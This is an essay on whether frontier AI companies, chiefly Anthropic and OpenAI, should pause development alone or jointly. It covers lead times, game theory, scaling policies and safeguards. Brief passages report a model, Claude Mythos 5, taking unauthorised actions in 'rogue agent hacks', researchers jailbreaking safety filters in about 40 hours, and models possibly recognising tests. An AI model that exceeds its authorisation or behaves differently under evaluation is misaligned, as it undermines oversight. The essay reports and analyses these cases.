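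Chip shortages have not held back other countries' developers for long, however. The US has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, and a Chinese model is now about three months behind the best closed ones. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a sixfold gain each year, at which rate a training run that needs 60,000 chips today would need about 10,000 in a year. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a shortage does even less to keep users from moving.

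A stop could also make chips easier for others to get. When a country burns less coal, the world price of coal falls and other countries burn more. Similarly, if several large laboratories stopped training, their cloud providers would have spare chips, which developers outside the rule could rent for less. A government could prevent this by restricting the idle chips as well as the laboratories.

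The remaining option is to cover nearly everyone, which the carbon research strongly supports. Chen and colleagues found that leakage falls by about 4.7 percentage points for every additional 10% of global emissions a scheme covers. One of the studies they reviewed estimated that leakage through trade would drop from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts. Since only about a dozen companies build frontier models, an agreement that covered the United States and China would include most of the work that a stop could displace.

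But a single developer outside the agreement matters more in AI than in steel, because anyone can copy a model once its weights are public, whereas a steelworks has limited capacity. One capable open-weight developer could supply everyone the rule had cut off, so d for users might stay high even if the agreement covered 95% of the industry. The rule would therefore have to bind open-weight developers too. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in 2026 and declined to impose one. Even a ban would leave existing models in circulation, and governments would still need a way to check one another's compliance.

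## Stopping alone: does it concede the frontier?

A developer that stops alone risks losing its place at the frontier as well as its customers. Anthropic gave this risk as a reason for no longer promising to pause by itself, and OpenAI has used a similar argument to call for rules that would bind every laboratory at once.

### The argument in four premises

The argument against stopping alone needs four claims to be true:

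1. Rivals will keep going when a careful developer stops.
2. They will catch up before the pause ends.
3. The new leader will be less careful.
4. A careful developer has to be at or near the front to reduce the risk from AI.

If any of them fails, a careful developer may be able to stop without making things worse.

Defending Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, Jared Kaplan told TIME magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

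Karnofsky's objection is narrower. He opposes promising a pause in advance, but he thinks one company's pause could some day be the best way to sound an alarm, and he has a private document on the circumstances that would call for it. Those circumstances depend on politics and on what evidence other people would find convincing, and he doubts that anyone can define them well enough beforehand to bind a company. The old policy would have forced Anthropic to stop when it first believed its models were dangerous, a point he expects to come long before the company could persuade anyone else.

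In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, and that its research institute would help build the systems for a credible slowdown, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. If each company could check that the others had stopped, none would have to stop alone. The day before Anthropic's statement, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules, not companies acting by themselves. Within days OpenAI also suggested an international body that could slow development, according to The Decoder.

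### Do rivals keep going?

Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested this. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model. At about the same time, its closest rival, Anthropic, said that its own most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It looked as though OpenAI had stopped and Anthropic had declined to.

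Then, at the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of its unreleased models for several weeks. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, the pause followed two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

So the claim that rivals never stop is too strong. In February Karnofsky predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's, and by September two had halted some of their training. But both had just seen their own models misbehave, which explains the pauses more simply than one company following the other. According to Nolan, Anthropic was only the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers had announced nothing comparable by then.

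### How long is the lead?

A pause gives up first place only if it lasts longer than the lead. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Raschka puts the lead over China at 93 days, which is shorter than Amodei's figures, but he covers only released models, and Amodei also knows about his company's unreleased models. A three-month halt would use up a quarter to a half of the lead on Amodei's figures and nearly all of it on Raschka's.

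If the leading American company stopped completely for three months, it could well fall behind another American company. But a lead shrinks only while rivals advance and the leader does not, so when OpenAI and Anthropic both lose several weeks in the same summer, the gap between them hardly changes.

Anthropic has partly accepted that a company can pause without falling behind if the pause is shorter than its lead, since it still promises to delay some models when it is clearly ahead of every competitor. Because companies are only a few months apart, that promise will seldom apply, and any delay will be short.

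### The six-week delay

Anthropic's delay at the end of 2026 is the best-documented case of a company slowing down without an incident forcing it to. The company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve weight security and alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects such as alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for a race this close.

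The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The estimate is so low because Anthropic's research and development continues during the delay. Its engineers can still run experiments, write better training code and use reinforcement learning to improve models that have already finished pretraining. They can also apply what they learn to the delayed run. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, six weeks of progress would let the same chips do about 23% more useful work, so the January run would produce a better model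 than the November run would have.

The delay is therefore weak evidence of how far a real stop would set a company back. A company that halted all its research for six weeks would fall behind by about six weeks. Anthropic halted one large computation, and postponing that part of its research probably slowed it the least. Lifland expects a larger effect from Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. If the company continued this throughout a takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

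The two-to-three-day figure is also a forecast of when dangerous capabilities arrive, not of how far Anthropic falls behind OpenAI. The same research drives both, so the lost lead is probably closer to days than weeks. Anthropic could lose more ground in the market, since its next model may reach customers several weeks later than planned.

### Who would take over?

If Anthropic stopped, the lead would pass first to its closest rival, which is likely to be another large American laboratory. Of these, OpenAI has gone furthest in public. It also paused some training in 2026 and has given one of its own models its highest hacking rating. The first and second companies may differ much less in how careful they are than the first and the tenth. The least careful developers would set the pace only if all the more careful ones stopped or fell behind.

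Every company can also argue that stopping would hand the frontier to a less careful rival. If four laboratories each believe that the other three are less careful, at most one of them is right, yet all four have a reason to keep going. The argument therefore can't show which of them should continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and policymakers make the same argument about China, fearing that a unilateral slowdown would hand it the frontier.

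Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the race. He told Axios that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, and Atlas Daily repeated his remarks in *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. Even if he is right, companies that helped create the race can still make matters worse by leaving it, so his argument does not settle what a company should do now.

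### What being in front is good for

Amodei thinks a careful company can lead others to be more careful, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He acknowledges a tension, because the leading company has the most influence but also speeds up the whole field. He adds that a company that is not ahead can still have this effect, but a weaker one.

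The clearest example of this influence comes from a time when Anthropic was not ahead. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its 2023 policy. OpenAI then had the strongest model available, GPT-4, yet it followed a smaller competitor on safety policy.

The strongest evidence for staying at the frontier comes from 2026. Amodei says the evidence of AI's power and risks has become "undeniable" in recent months, and his main example is Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability showed that frontier models threaten cybersecurity. A company several months behind would not have discovered this first, and could not have held the model back before anyone else had one like it.

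Whether a careful company should stop alone can depend on how much more likely AI is to go well if that company builds it instead of a rival. In a comment under StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley supposes that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does, in which case stopping alone is a bad bet.

We can extend his example by supposing that a stop by everyone would raise the chance from 80% to 95%, a gain of 0.15. Let d be the careful company's advantage over its rivals (here 0.20), x the chance that a pause costs it the lead, and q the chance that its pause leads everyone to stop. The pause is worthwhile if q is at least dx / (0.15 + dx).

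| Chance that the pause costs the lead | Required chance that everyone stops, if the careful company is 20 points safer | Required chance, if it is 5 points safer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57% | 25% |
| 25% | 25% | 8% |
| 10% | 12% | 3% |

With a large advantage and certain loss of the lead, the company needs better than even odds that everyone will follow it. With a small advantage and a pause well within the lead, a 3% chance is enough. (The percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

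Some supporters of a unilateral pause argue that the advantage of having a more careful company in the lead must be close to zero. They say that if a sufficiently capable AI can solve alignment, any leading company will use it for that, since no company wants to lose control of its own models. If alignment is extremely hard, they say, it makes no difference which company fails at it. This argument omits the case in which alignment is solvable, but only by a developer that spends more time and money on it than competition encourages. The argument for staying ahead depends on that case, and companies have a strong incentive to consider it likely.

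### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. In July 2026, Axios called the AI companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. Karnofsky strongly disagrees, because he believes some companies not far behind the frontier, which he does not name, would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

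This alone doesn't rule out a prisoner's dilemma, since players in one are also glad when the other side stops. His claim is a real objection only if those companies would also refuse a joint stop. A company in second or third place might well refuse, because a joint stop would keep it behind. The table compares invented payoffs for such a rival with those for a player in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

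| Outcome | Rival's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff of a rival that wants to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Careful company stops, rival races | 4 | 4 |
| Both stop | 3 | 1 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |
| Rival stops, careful company races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the careful company can offer to stop and threaten to start again if the rival cheats. The threat works because a return to racing would cut the rival's payoff from 3 to 1. It doesn't work against the rival that wants to catch up, because carrying it out would raise that rival's payoff from 1 to 2.

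A government could hold either rival to a joint stop by penalising cheating, provided the penalty exceeds 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and 3 for the rival that wants to catch up. If Karnofsky is right, one company's stop cannot start a chain of voluntary stops, and a joint pause of the kind Anthropic discussed in June would also fail unless governments enforced it on the companies that were behind. His argument is a good reason not to rely on voluntary pauses and a better reason to regulate. He accepts this, writing that companies can't be left to handle the problem alone.

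Preferences may have changed since he wrote in February. In September Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, agreed that AI development should slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That month Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The summer's pauses are stronger evidence than these statements because pausing required the companies to give something up. Together, the statements and pauses suggest that at least the top two companies would prefer a joint slowdown to a race. It is much less clear what the companies trailing them want, or what Beijing wants.

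### A pause as a signal

After Anthropic's June essay, some of its critics proposed that the company stop all capabilities work for three months. Under the proposal, it would put everything into safety, let outsiders verify the halt, warn publicly that it might accidentally create an AI nobody could control, and ask the other laboratories to join.

They expected heavy pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders had said they would stop if others did. They thought three months was too short for Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers to gain much ground, and hoped talks on international regulation might begin in the meantime.

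Two costly choices had already brought Anthropic attention and customers. After it withheld Mythos from general release, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office called for a German AI safety institute. When it refused the Pentagon's demands, its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days, according to Atlas Daily.

Both precedents are weaker than they look. Mythos posed a specific danger that banks and security agencies could confirm, and Anthropic held back a finished model without stopping development. In the Pentagon case, it turned away one customer. If the company halted for three months over a danger that nobody can yet demonstrate, it would be asking governments to take its word for it.

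Other replies concern timing. A company can probably make this gesture only once, and if it resumed after three months without much progress on safety, its next warning would be less convincing. Some people who accept the need for a global pause would therefore wait until more researchers at more laboratories are worried. Karnofsky expects a lone pause in the current political climate to make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He also compares a lone pause to the leader of a race proposing a draw. The others are more likely to accept a draw from someone who is winning, so a company that falls behind before proposing one has less to offer.

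A short pause is attractive because the company gives up little, but that also makes it a less convincing sign that the company fears its own models. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a company really has this fear. If a company that does would stop completely half the time, and one that is only pretending would do so 5% of the time, a full stop raises the officials' estimate to 81%. If the fearful company would also make a brief delay half the time, but the pretending one would do so 40% of the time, a brief delay raises the estimate only to 35%.

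One commenter under StanislavKrym's post questioned the six-week delay, asking whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake pause announced so publicly. Outside verification would answer the doubt better, and the three-month proposal included it.

### Pausing in order to negotiate

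Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project would have the United States halt AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing to China.

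This proposal allows for the possibility that a rival may not stop. It would give up some of the lead to find out, and it includes a plan in case the rival doesn't. If Amodei's estimate of the Chinese lag is right, negotiators would have at most 6 to 12 months before China caught up. If Raschka's is right, they would have about three months, which is very little time to negotiate a treaty.

Amodei also wants coordination with China, but alongside continued development and export controls. He applauds the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. Lifland thinks Amodei relies too much on a slowdown within the United States, and the two disagree mainly about how long a slowdown has to last. Amodei believes that with the right choices the risks can become "very small". Lifland expects that reducing them that far would take many years of slowdown, far longer than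 the American lead over China.

The case for continuing in order to stay ahead is strongest if safety work needs slightly more time than the leader's lead provides. If a few extra months are enough, the leader can do the work and still finish first. If it needs ten years, the lead will run out long before the work is done, and protecting the lead matters only for bargaining.

### Replacing lone stops with shared ones

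Since the summer, the companies and their staff have mostly asked for limits that everyone would follow together. In July, 1,134 people working at OpenAI and other AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The appeal was unusual because many signatories work on the models that a slowdown would delay.

By September OpenAI was publicly asking for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed common measurements and incident reporting. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Pachocki's position in *An Alien Mind* as being that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if it had to, but that this would not be enough without international coordination to enforce formal safety standards.

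The most detailed version is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Perplexity, a score based on how well a model predicts text, would help measure progress, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

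According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from being left behind, and says its own pause came "at a real competitive cost". The proposal addresses the claim that rivals will keep going by holding all laboratories to the same check at the same level of capability.

But OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored the rules. Without independent checks, a company that stopped at a threshold would have only its rivals' word that they had stopped too. A company trying to catch up could also refuse to join, or join and cheat, if there were no penalty.

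The Straits Times (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* that the three companies were already exploring a body that might do the checking, modelled on the regulator that oversees American brokers and investment firms. The model works for brokers because federal law requires nearly all of them to join, and the regulator can fine members or expel them from the business. AI developers have no such obligation, and these three companies are not the ones most likely to race ahead during someone else's pause.

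## Do conditional regimes avoid the incentives or hide them?

The limits OpenAI proposed in November 2026 are conditional, since a developer could pass each threshold after showing it had enough safeguards. Supporters think such a rule removes the reason to hide a dangerous result. Critics think it merely replaces that reason with one to exaggerate safeguards.

### When safeguards are affordable

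Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the protections its policy required for any model that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed this threshold unless it could show otherwise.

Opus 4 was clearly better than its predecessor at some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed differently from any model they had tested. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that the model needed ASL-3 protections but could not rule out that it did. It activated them and reserved the right to remove them if further testing showed that the previous protections were enough.

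Anthropic could make this declaration without delaying its release because it had prepared the protections in advance. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not the tests required them, so they were ready when the unclear results arrived. Running them still took what Anthropic described as a moderate amount of extra computing power, and they annoyed customers whose legitimate requests they blocked. A company that starts building protections only after a positive result has to delay its release, so it has much more to gain from a negative one.

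The main new protection was Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters that scan what users type and what Claude writes, and interrupt a dangerous answer as it appears. To build them, Anthropic listed prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated example conversations of each kind, and trained separate language models on these examples. At first the filters covered only biological weapons. Slower monitors check conversations afterwards, and Anthropic pays outsiders who find a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably gets past the safeguards.

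Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models this hard to jailbreak without a policy much like the one it had. The filters needed help from the teams that run the company's servers, handle complaints and deal with the cloud companies that resell Claude, all of which had other priorities. A public goal with the leadership's backing got them to cooperate. His claim can't be tested, but it is more credible because he had spent a year trying to replace the policy. He is also unsure whether the filters were worth the effort.

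Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks these safeguards make little difference. He estimated that getting past them takes about ten hours of work on almost any model, which would hardly delay someone planning a biological weapon. His example concerned a chemical weapon, which the filters did not cover. But the researchers behind that example later got past the biological filters too, with about 40 person-hours of work, and reported the flaw so that Anthropic could fix it. That much work would put off a casual user, but a team spending months on a weapon could spare the time.

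### Who decides that safeguards are good enough?

Under ASL-3, Anthropic's tests had to show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic said in a footnote to the policy that it had not set how many hours testers should spend, what access they should have or what score counted as a pass. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided both whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were adequate.

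Outsiders can attack the filters on a public model, as the 40-hour attempt showed, but they can't easily check whether a spy could steal the model's weights, because that depends on the company's internal systems. A conditional rule may therefore replace a question that outsiders can partly answer with one that they have to leave to the developer.

A company can match its staffing closely to a requirement, as Anthropic did with the security half of ASL-3. It expected the work to need roughly 5% to 10% of its employees, and it reported 5.2% when it switched the protections on. These figures don't measure the quality of the work, which included more than 100 new security controls. One of them limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so a thief would need a long time to copy such large files.

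### Changing a standard as it comes due

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves its ASL-3 security standard required it to stop. The old wording excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone at the company who had standing access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

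Anthropic explained in its change log that the weapons threat involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so they hardly affected the risk. The company's own activation report makes this less convincing. In it, Anthropic warned that a thief could run a stolen model on other computers, out of reach of its filters, and so have the long, unrestricted conversations the company was worried about. One disloyal employee who published the weights would give everyone that access.

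There is an innocent explanation for the timing. Karnofsky recalls that staff disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection even against technically skilled colleagues with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it set a lower bar, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without the new limits on data leaving its systems. Firms often discover that a rule is unclear only when they have to comply with it, and Anthropic published the change and its reason. Still, the company chose the interpretation it could meet, just before the standard first applied.

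Other requirements changed in a similar way. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the next level of protection, by the time it reached ASL-3. *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that Anthropic released Opus 4 without publicly defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Anthropic's change log does list its March 2025 decision to stop promising tests for the next level in advance, on the grounds that dangerous abilities do not appear in neat groups.

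In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it also extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. It argued that rushing makes the tests worse, which is plausible. Each change has a reasonable defence, but together they made the policy easier to satisfy.

### Escape clauses tied to rivals

A developer can also keep a demanding standard in its written policy and reserve the right to ignore it if a rival does worse. METR suggested such a clause when it introduced the idea of scaling policies in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI later wrote their own versions.

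| Clause | When the developer may loosen its rule | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suggestion, 2023 | Rivals' work poses unacceptable risk, and the developer has tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation | Tell its staff, board and government that its own work is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, 2024–2026 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk | Acknowledge the overall risk, including its own, and press the US government to act |
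| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm |

A developer would find METR's version painful to use, because it would have to admit that its own work is dangerous. Under OpenAI's version, the developer instead has to conclude that its change adds little danger. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, which limits how far it can lower them, but a company in a hurry would still want to reach that conclusion.

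It is also often true, and this is the main trouble with it. Suppose five companies each sell a model without filters, and each model alone gives an attacker an even chance of getting the help he needs. With four of the models on sale, his chance of success with at least one is about 94%, and the fifth raises it to 97%. The fifth company can honestly claim that it adds only three percentage points. So can each of the other four, although the attacker would get no help if all five held back. (The numbers are invented and treat his attempts as independent.)

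Williams and Freund note that a company using such a clause has an incentive to argue that it adds little risk even when it adds a lot. The company must also judge its rivals' safeguards, about which it knows little. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it will often lack the information to tell whether its promises about competitors apply.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 instead of invoking its clause. Karnofsky thought invoking the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Critics drew much the same lesson from the rewrite.

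### Arguing over what the rule requires

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows another way a developer can avoid a condition, which is to rely on ambiguous wording. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by skipping the extra safeguards, and OpenAI replied that the wording of its own framework was ambiguous.

OpenAI may well have intended its narrower reading all along. But a law that makes companies follow rules they write themselves gives them a reason to write vaguely, since a company can't easily break a rule with two reasonable meanings. The company also gets to choose between those meanings when one of them would block a product launch.

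Anthropic stated in its 2025 policy that where the wording was unintentionally ambiguous, it would follow the judgement of its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer and then try to clarify the text in the next version. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), said the early versions had ambiguities "you could drive a truck through", but denied that the company had a secret version that settled them.

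### Achievable targets and the grey zone

One of the two lessons Karnofsky draws from Anthropic's experience is that a safety rule motivates people best when its target is "ambitious but achievable". Stopping most jailbreaks was difficult, but staff could see how to do it, and they did much of it. He says the ASL-3 security requirement was either achievable but not very ambitious, or ambitious but out of reach, depending on how one read it.

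ASL-4 requires protection against state-backed hackers, which was unachievable under any interpretation of the standard. A company that sells its model worldwide keeps copies of the weights in many internet-connected data centres, and Karnofsky saw only one alternative to a long pause, which was to sell the model in very limited settings. At that point safeguards cost nearly as much as the model is worth, and the conditional rule works like a hard stop.

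He describes a loss of the urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work, as well as pressure to judge models harmless. Staff could work on long shots that would probably waste their time, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not come due. Because the target was impossible, they had little incentive to build the protection it described.

Habryka says he told Anthropic employees for years that no company could meet this standard at the pace they planned, and that they dismissed him and assured him the company was on track and ready to pause if it failed. This is his recollection of private conversations, but Karnofsky admits that he too doubted such security was possible on a short timetable. Karnofsky supported the target anyway, expecting companies to object to anything unrealistic, but a company can easily accept a demand that won't constrain it for several years.

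Karnofsky's other lesson is about the "grey zone", where a company can't show that its model is safe but also can't convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic entered this zone over biological weapons in May 2025 and was still there more than nine months later, despite its laboratory trial. Karnofsky had once imagined a single line that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious harm and late enough to win support for global action, but he now thinks no such line exists.

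The grey zone matters little when safeguards are practical, because a company can switch them on when it enters the zone, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. When no adequate safeguard exists, the same rule would make the company stop as soon as it entered the zone, possibly years before it could persuade a government or a rival to stop too. Karnofsky expects outsiders to see such a pause as a false alarm.

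This is a good argument about persuasion but a weaker one about danger. A model that might be catastrophic does not become safer because nobody else is worried yet. Mowshowitz finds it reasonably strong to argue that a company should not impose such a risk on the world, whatever its rivals do. Karnofsky thinks that, with rivals unwilling to stop, a promise to halt in the grey zone would do less good than the flexibility to act as the situation required, though he does not claim that continuing is safe.

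Choosing targets for their achievability also has a drawback. Anthropic's old policy was based on what would make a dangerous model safe, and the measures required were sometimes impossible to carry out. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap is based on what staff can deliver, which may not be enough. In April 2026, about five weeks after the new policy took effect, Anthropic announced that it had met two of its goals, which were to launch a set of ambitious research projects and to write an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. These goals were easy to meet, though the company replaced the first with more detailed ones.

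The goal on finding jailbreaks was harder, and Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of reaching it when it set the target. It built an automated system, compared the system's results with five months of outsiders' findings on its biological weapons filters, and finished nearly three months early. This fits Karnofsky's view that people work hard towards a target they think they can reach, although Anthropic both set the target and judged whether it had met it.

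### Reports with no automatic consequence

Anthropic's main substitute for the pause commitment is the Risk Report. In it, the company must describe the dangers it has considered, the evidence, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify going ahead. The report covers public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research. Anthropic has promised to admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they seem to add little to the risk from rivals' models.

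Nothing has to stop if the answer is bad, and Karnofsky thinks this makes honesty easier because staff no longer have to argue that a model is below a threshold to keep the company running. The worked example partly supports him. A company that only has to report a positive result can release the model anyway. Like the company with no stop rule, it therefore has no reason to weaken the test, but the dangerous model still goes on sale.

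If publishing the finding brings lawsuits and drives away customers, the company again has a reason to avoid a positive result. Karnofsky relies on embarrassment to keep the company working towards its goals, but embarrassment also gives it a reason to soften its report.

Some of this pressure can help. After Anthropic published its account of the ASL-3 filters, staff who wanted to loosen them were often told they would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky says this discouraged, but did not rule out, changes that would increase risk.

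Outsiders can also dispute more than a verdict of "not crossed". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals of its own, into eight claims. One is that severe, unknown misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence, none of which it thinks justifies more than "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on its own. Several modest pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they do not share a flaw. Anthropic lists one possible shared flaw, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. An outside researcher can challenge the argument on this point, which would be difficult if Anthropic published only the verdict.

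Anthropic still controls much of the process. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide how to act on it. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on how dangerous rivals already are, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy, must also approve. An independent review is required only when a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out information that matters to the overall assessment.

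Anthropic has tightened some of these rules since February and loosened others. In April the trust gained the power to demand an outside review. In July the company stopped sharing full reports with all staff who hold regular clearance and instead promised to share them with at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some material. An outside reviewer has about 30 days from receiving the report, so the review may appear after the company has made its decision.

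Williams and Freund doubt that a report can replace a pause as a warning. A company that halted would show that it took the danger seriously, while one that published a high estimate of risk and released the model anyway would attract much less attention. They still prefer the new policy because they think Anthropic's other options were to keep its promise and fall behind, or to keep it and use the escape clause, and that both were worse than admitting what it would really do.

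A company can still pause without a rule requiring it to. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This counts against the fear that the rewrite would leave Anthropic unwilling to pause. But Anthropic chose when to pause and will choose when to resume, and it paused while its lead was comfortable enough to allow it.

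### The case for a line that does not move

Defenders of unconditional lines worry most about motivated reasoning, in which people find arguments for the conclusion they want and sincerely believe them. Conditional regimes contain many doubtful questions, and without lying about a test, people who want work to continue can settle each one in favor of continuing.

Suppose a model is too dangerous to release. Under a conditional regime, the company stops only if it correctly decides that the model has crossed the threshold, that the safeguards are inadequate, that the escape clause about rivals does not apply, that the policy's wording means what it seems to mean, and that the policy should stay as it is. If it gets each decision right 80% of the time, it stops in about 33% of cases. A hard stop with no escape clause removes the decisions about safeguards and rivals, so the company stops in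 about 51% of cases.

The comparison assumes that a hard stop does not make the remaining decisions harder to get right. If it raises the stakes so much that the company gets each of them right less than about 69% of the time, the conditional regime does better. (The percentages are invented, and the decisions would not be independent in practice.) Most of the disagreement is about whether a firm line, which leaves fewer places for self-deception, is worth the added pressure on each of them.

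Chris Painter of METR raised a related worry about Anthropic's rewrite. He told TIME magazine that a threshold that is either reached or not can act as a tripwire, whereas a series of reports might allow a "frog-boiling" effect in which the danger rises slowly and no single moment causes alarm. Karnofsky accepts that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but he believes rigid ones can trap a company in commitments that do nothing for safety.

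Both sides could cite Anthropic's first threshold for self-copying models. Its 2023 policy required stronger protections for any model that reached the threshold. A year later the company decided that these abilities, at the level it had chosen, did not need such protections, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. An immovable hard stop at the original threshold would have ended work over abilities that Anthropic soon considered manageable. A critic would answer that a company approaching its own threshold should not be the one to decide that it was set in the wrong place.

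Habryka argues that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. He compares such a company to a website that promises never to pass on its users' private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and passes them on. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had been describing what the text required, not claiming that the text would never change.

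Mowshowitz thinks the policy had only ever been enforced by Anthropic's fear of the anger that followed, since the company knew people would be furious if it broke its word. Karnofsky complains that outsiders treated the policy as binding, and Mowshowitz objects that this uses their anger as a reason to stop making promises. He also notes that Karnofsky expects governments to require mainly what companies already do, which is a reason for companies to commit to more.

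Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and says the long effort shows that Anthropic could not revise the policy at will. According to Thomas, many Anthropic employees could read early discussion of a new approach in January 2025. Outsiders had no such warning, and the version the company published that May still opened with the old promise.

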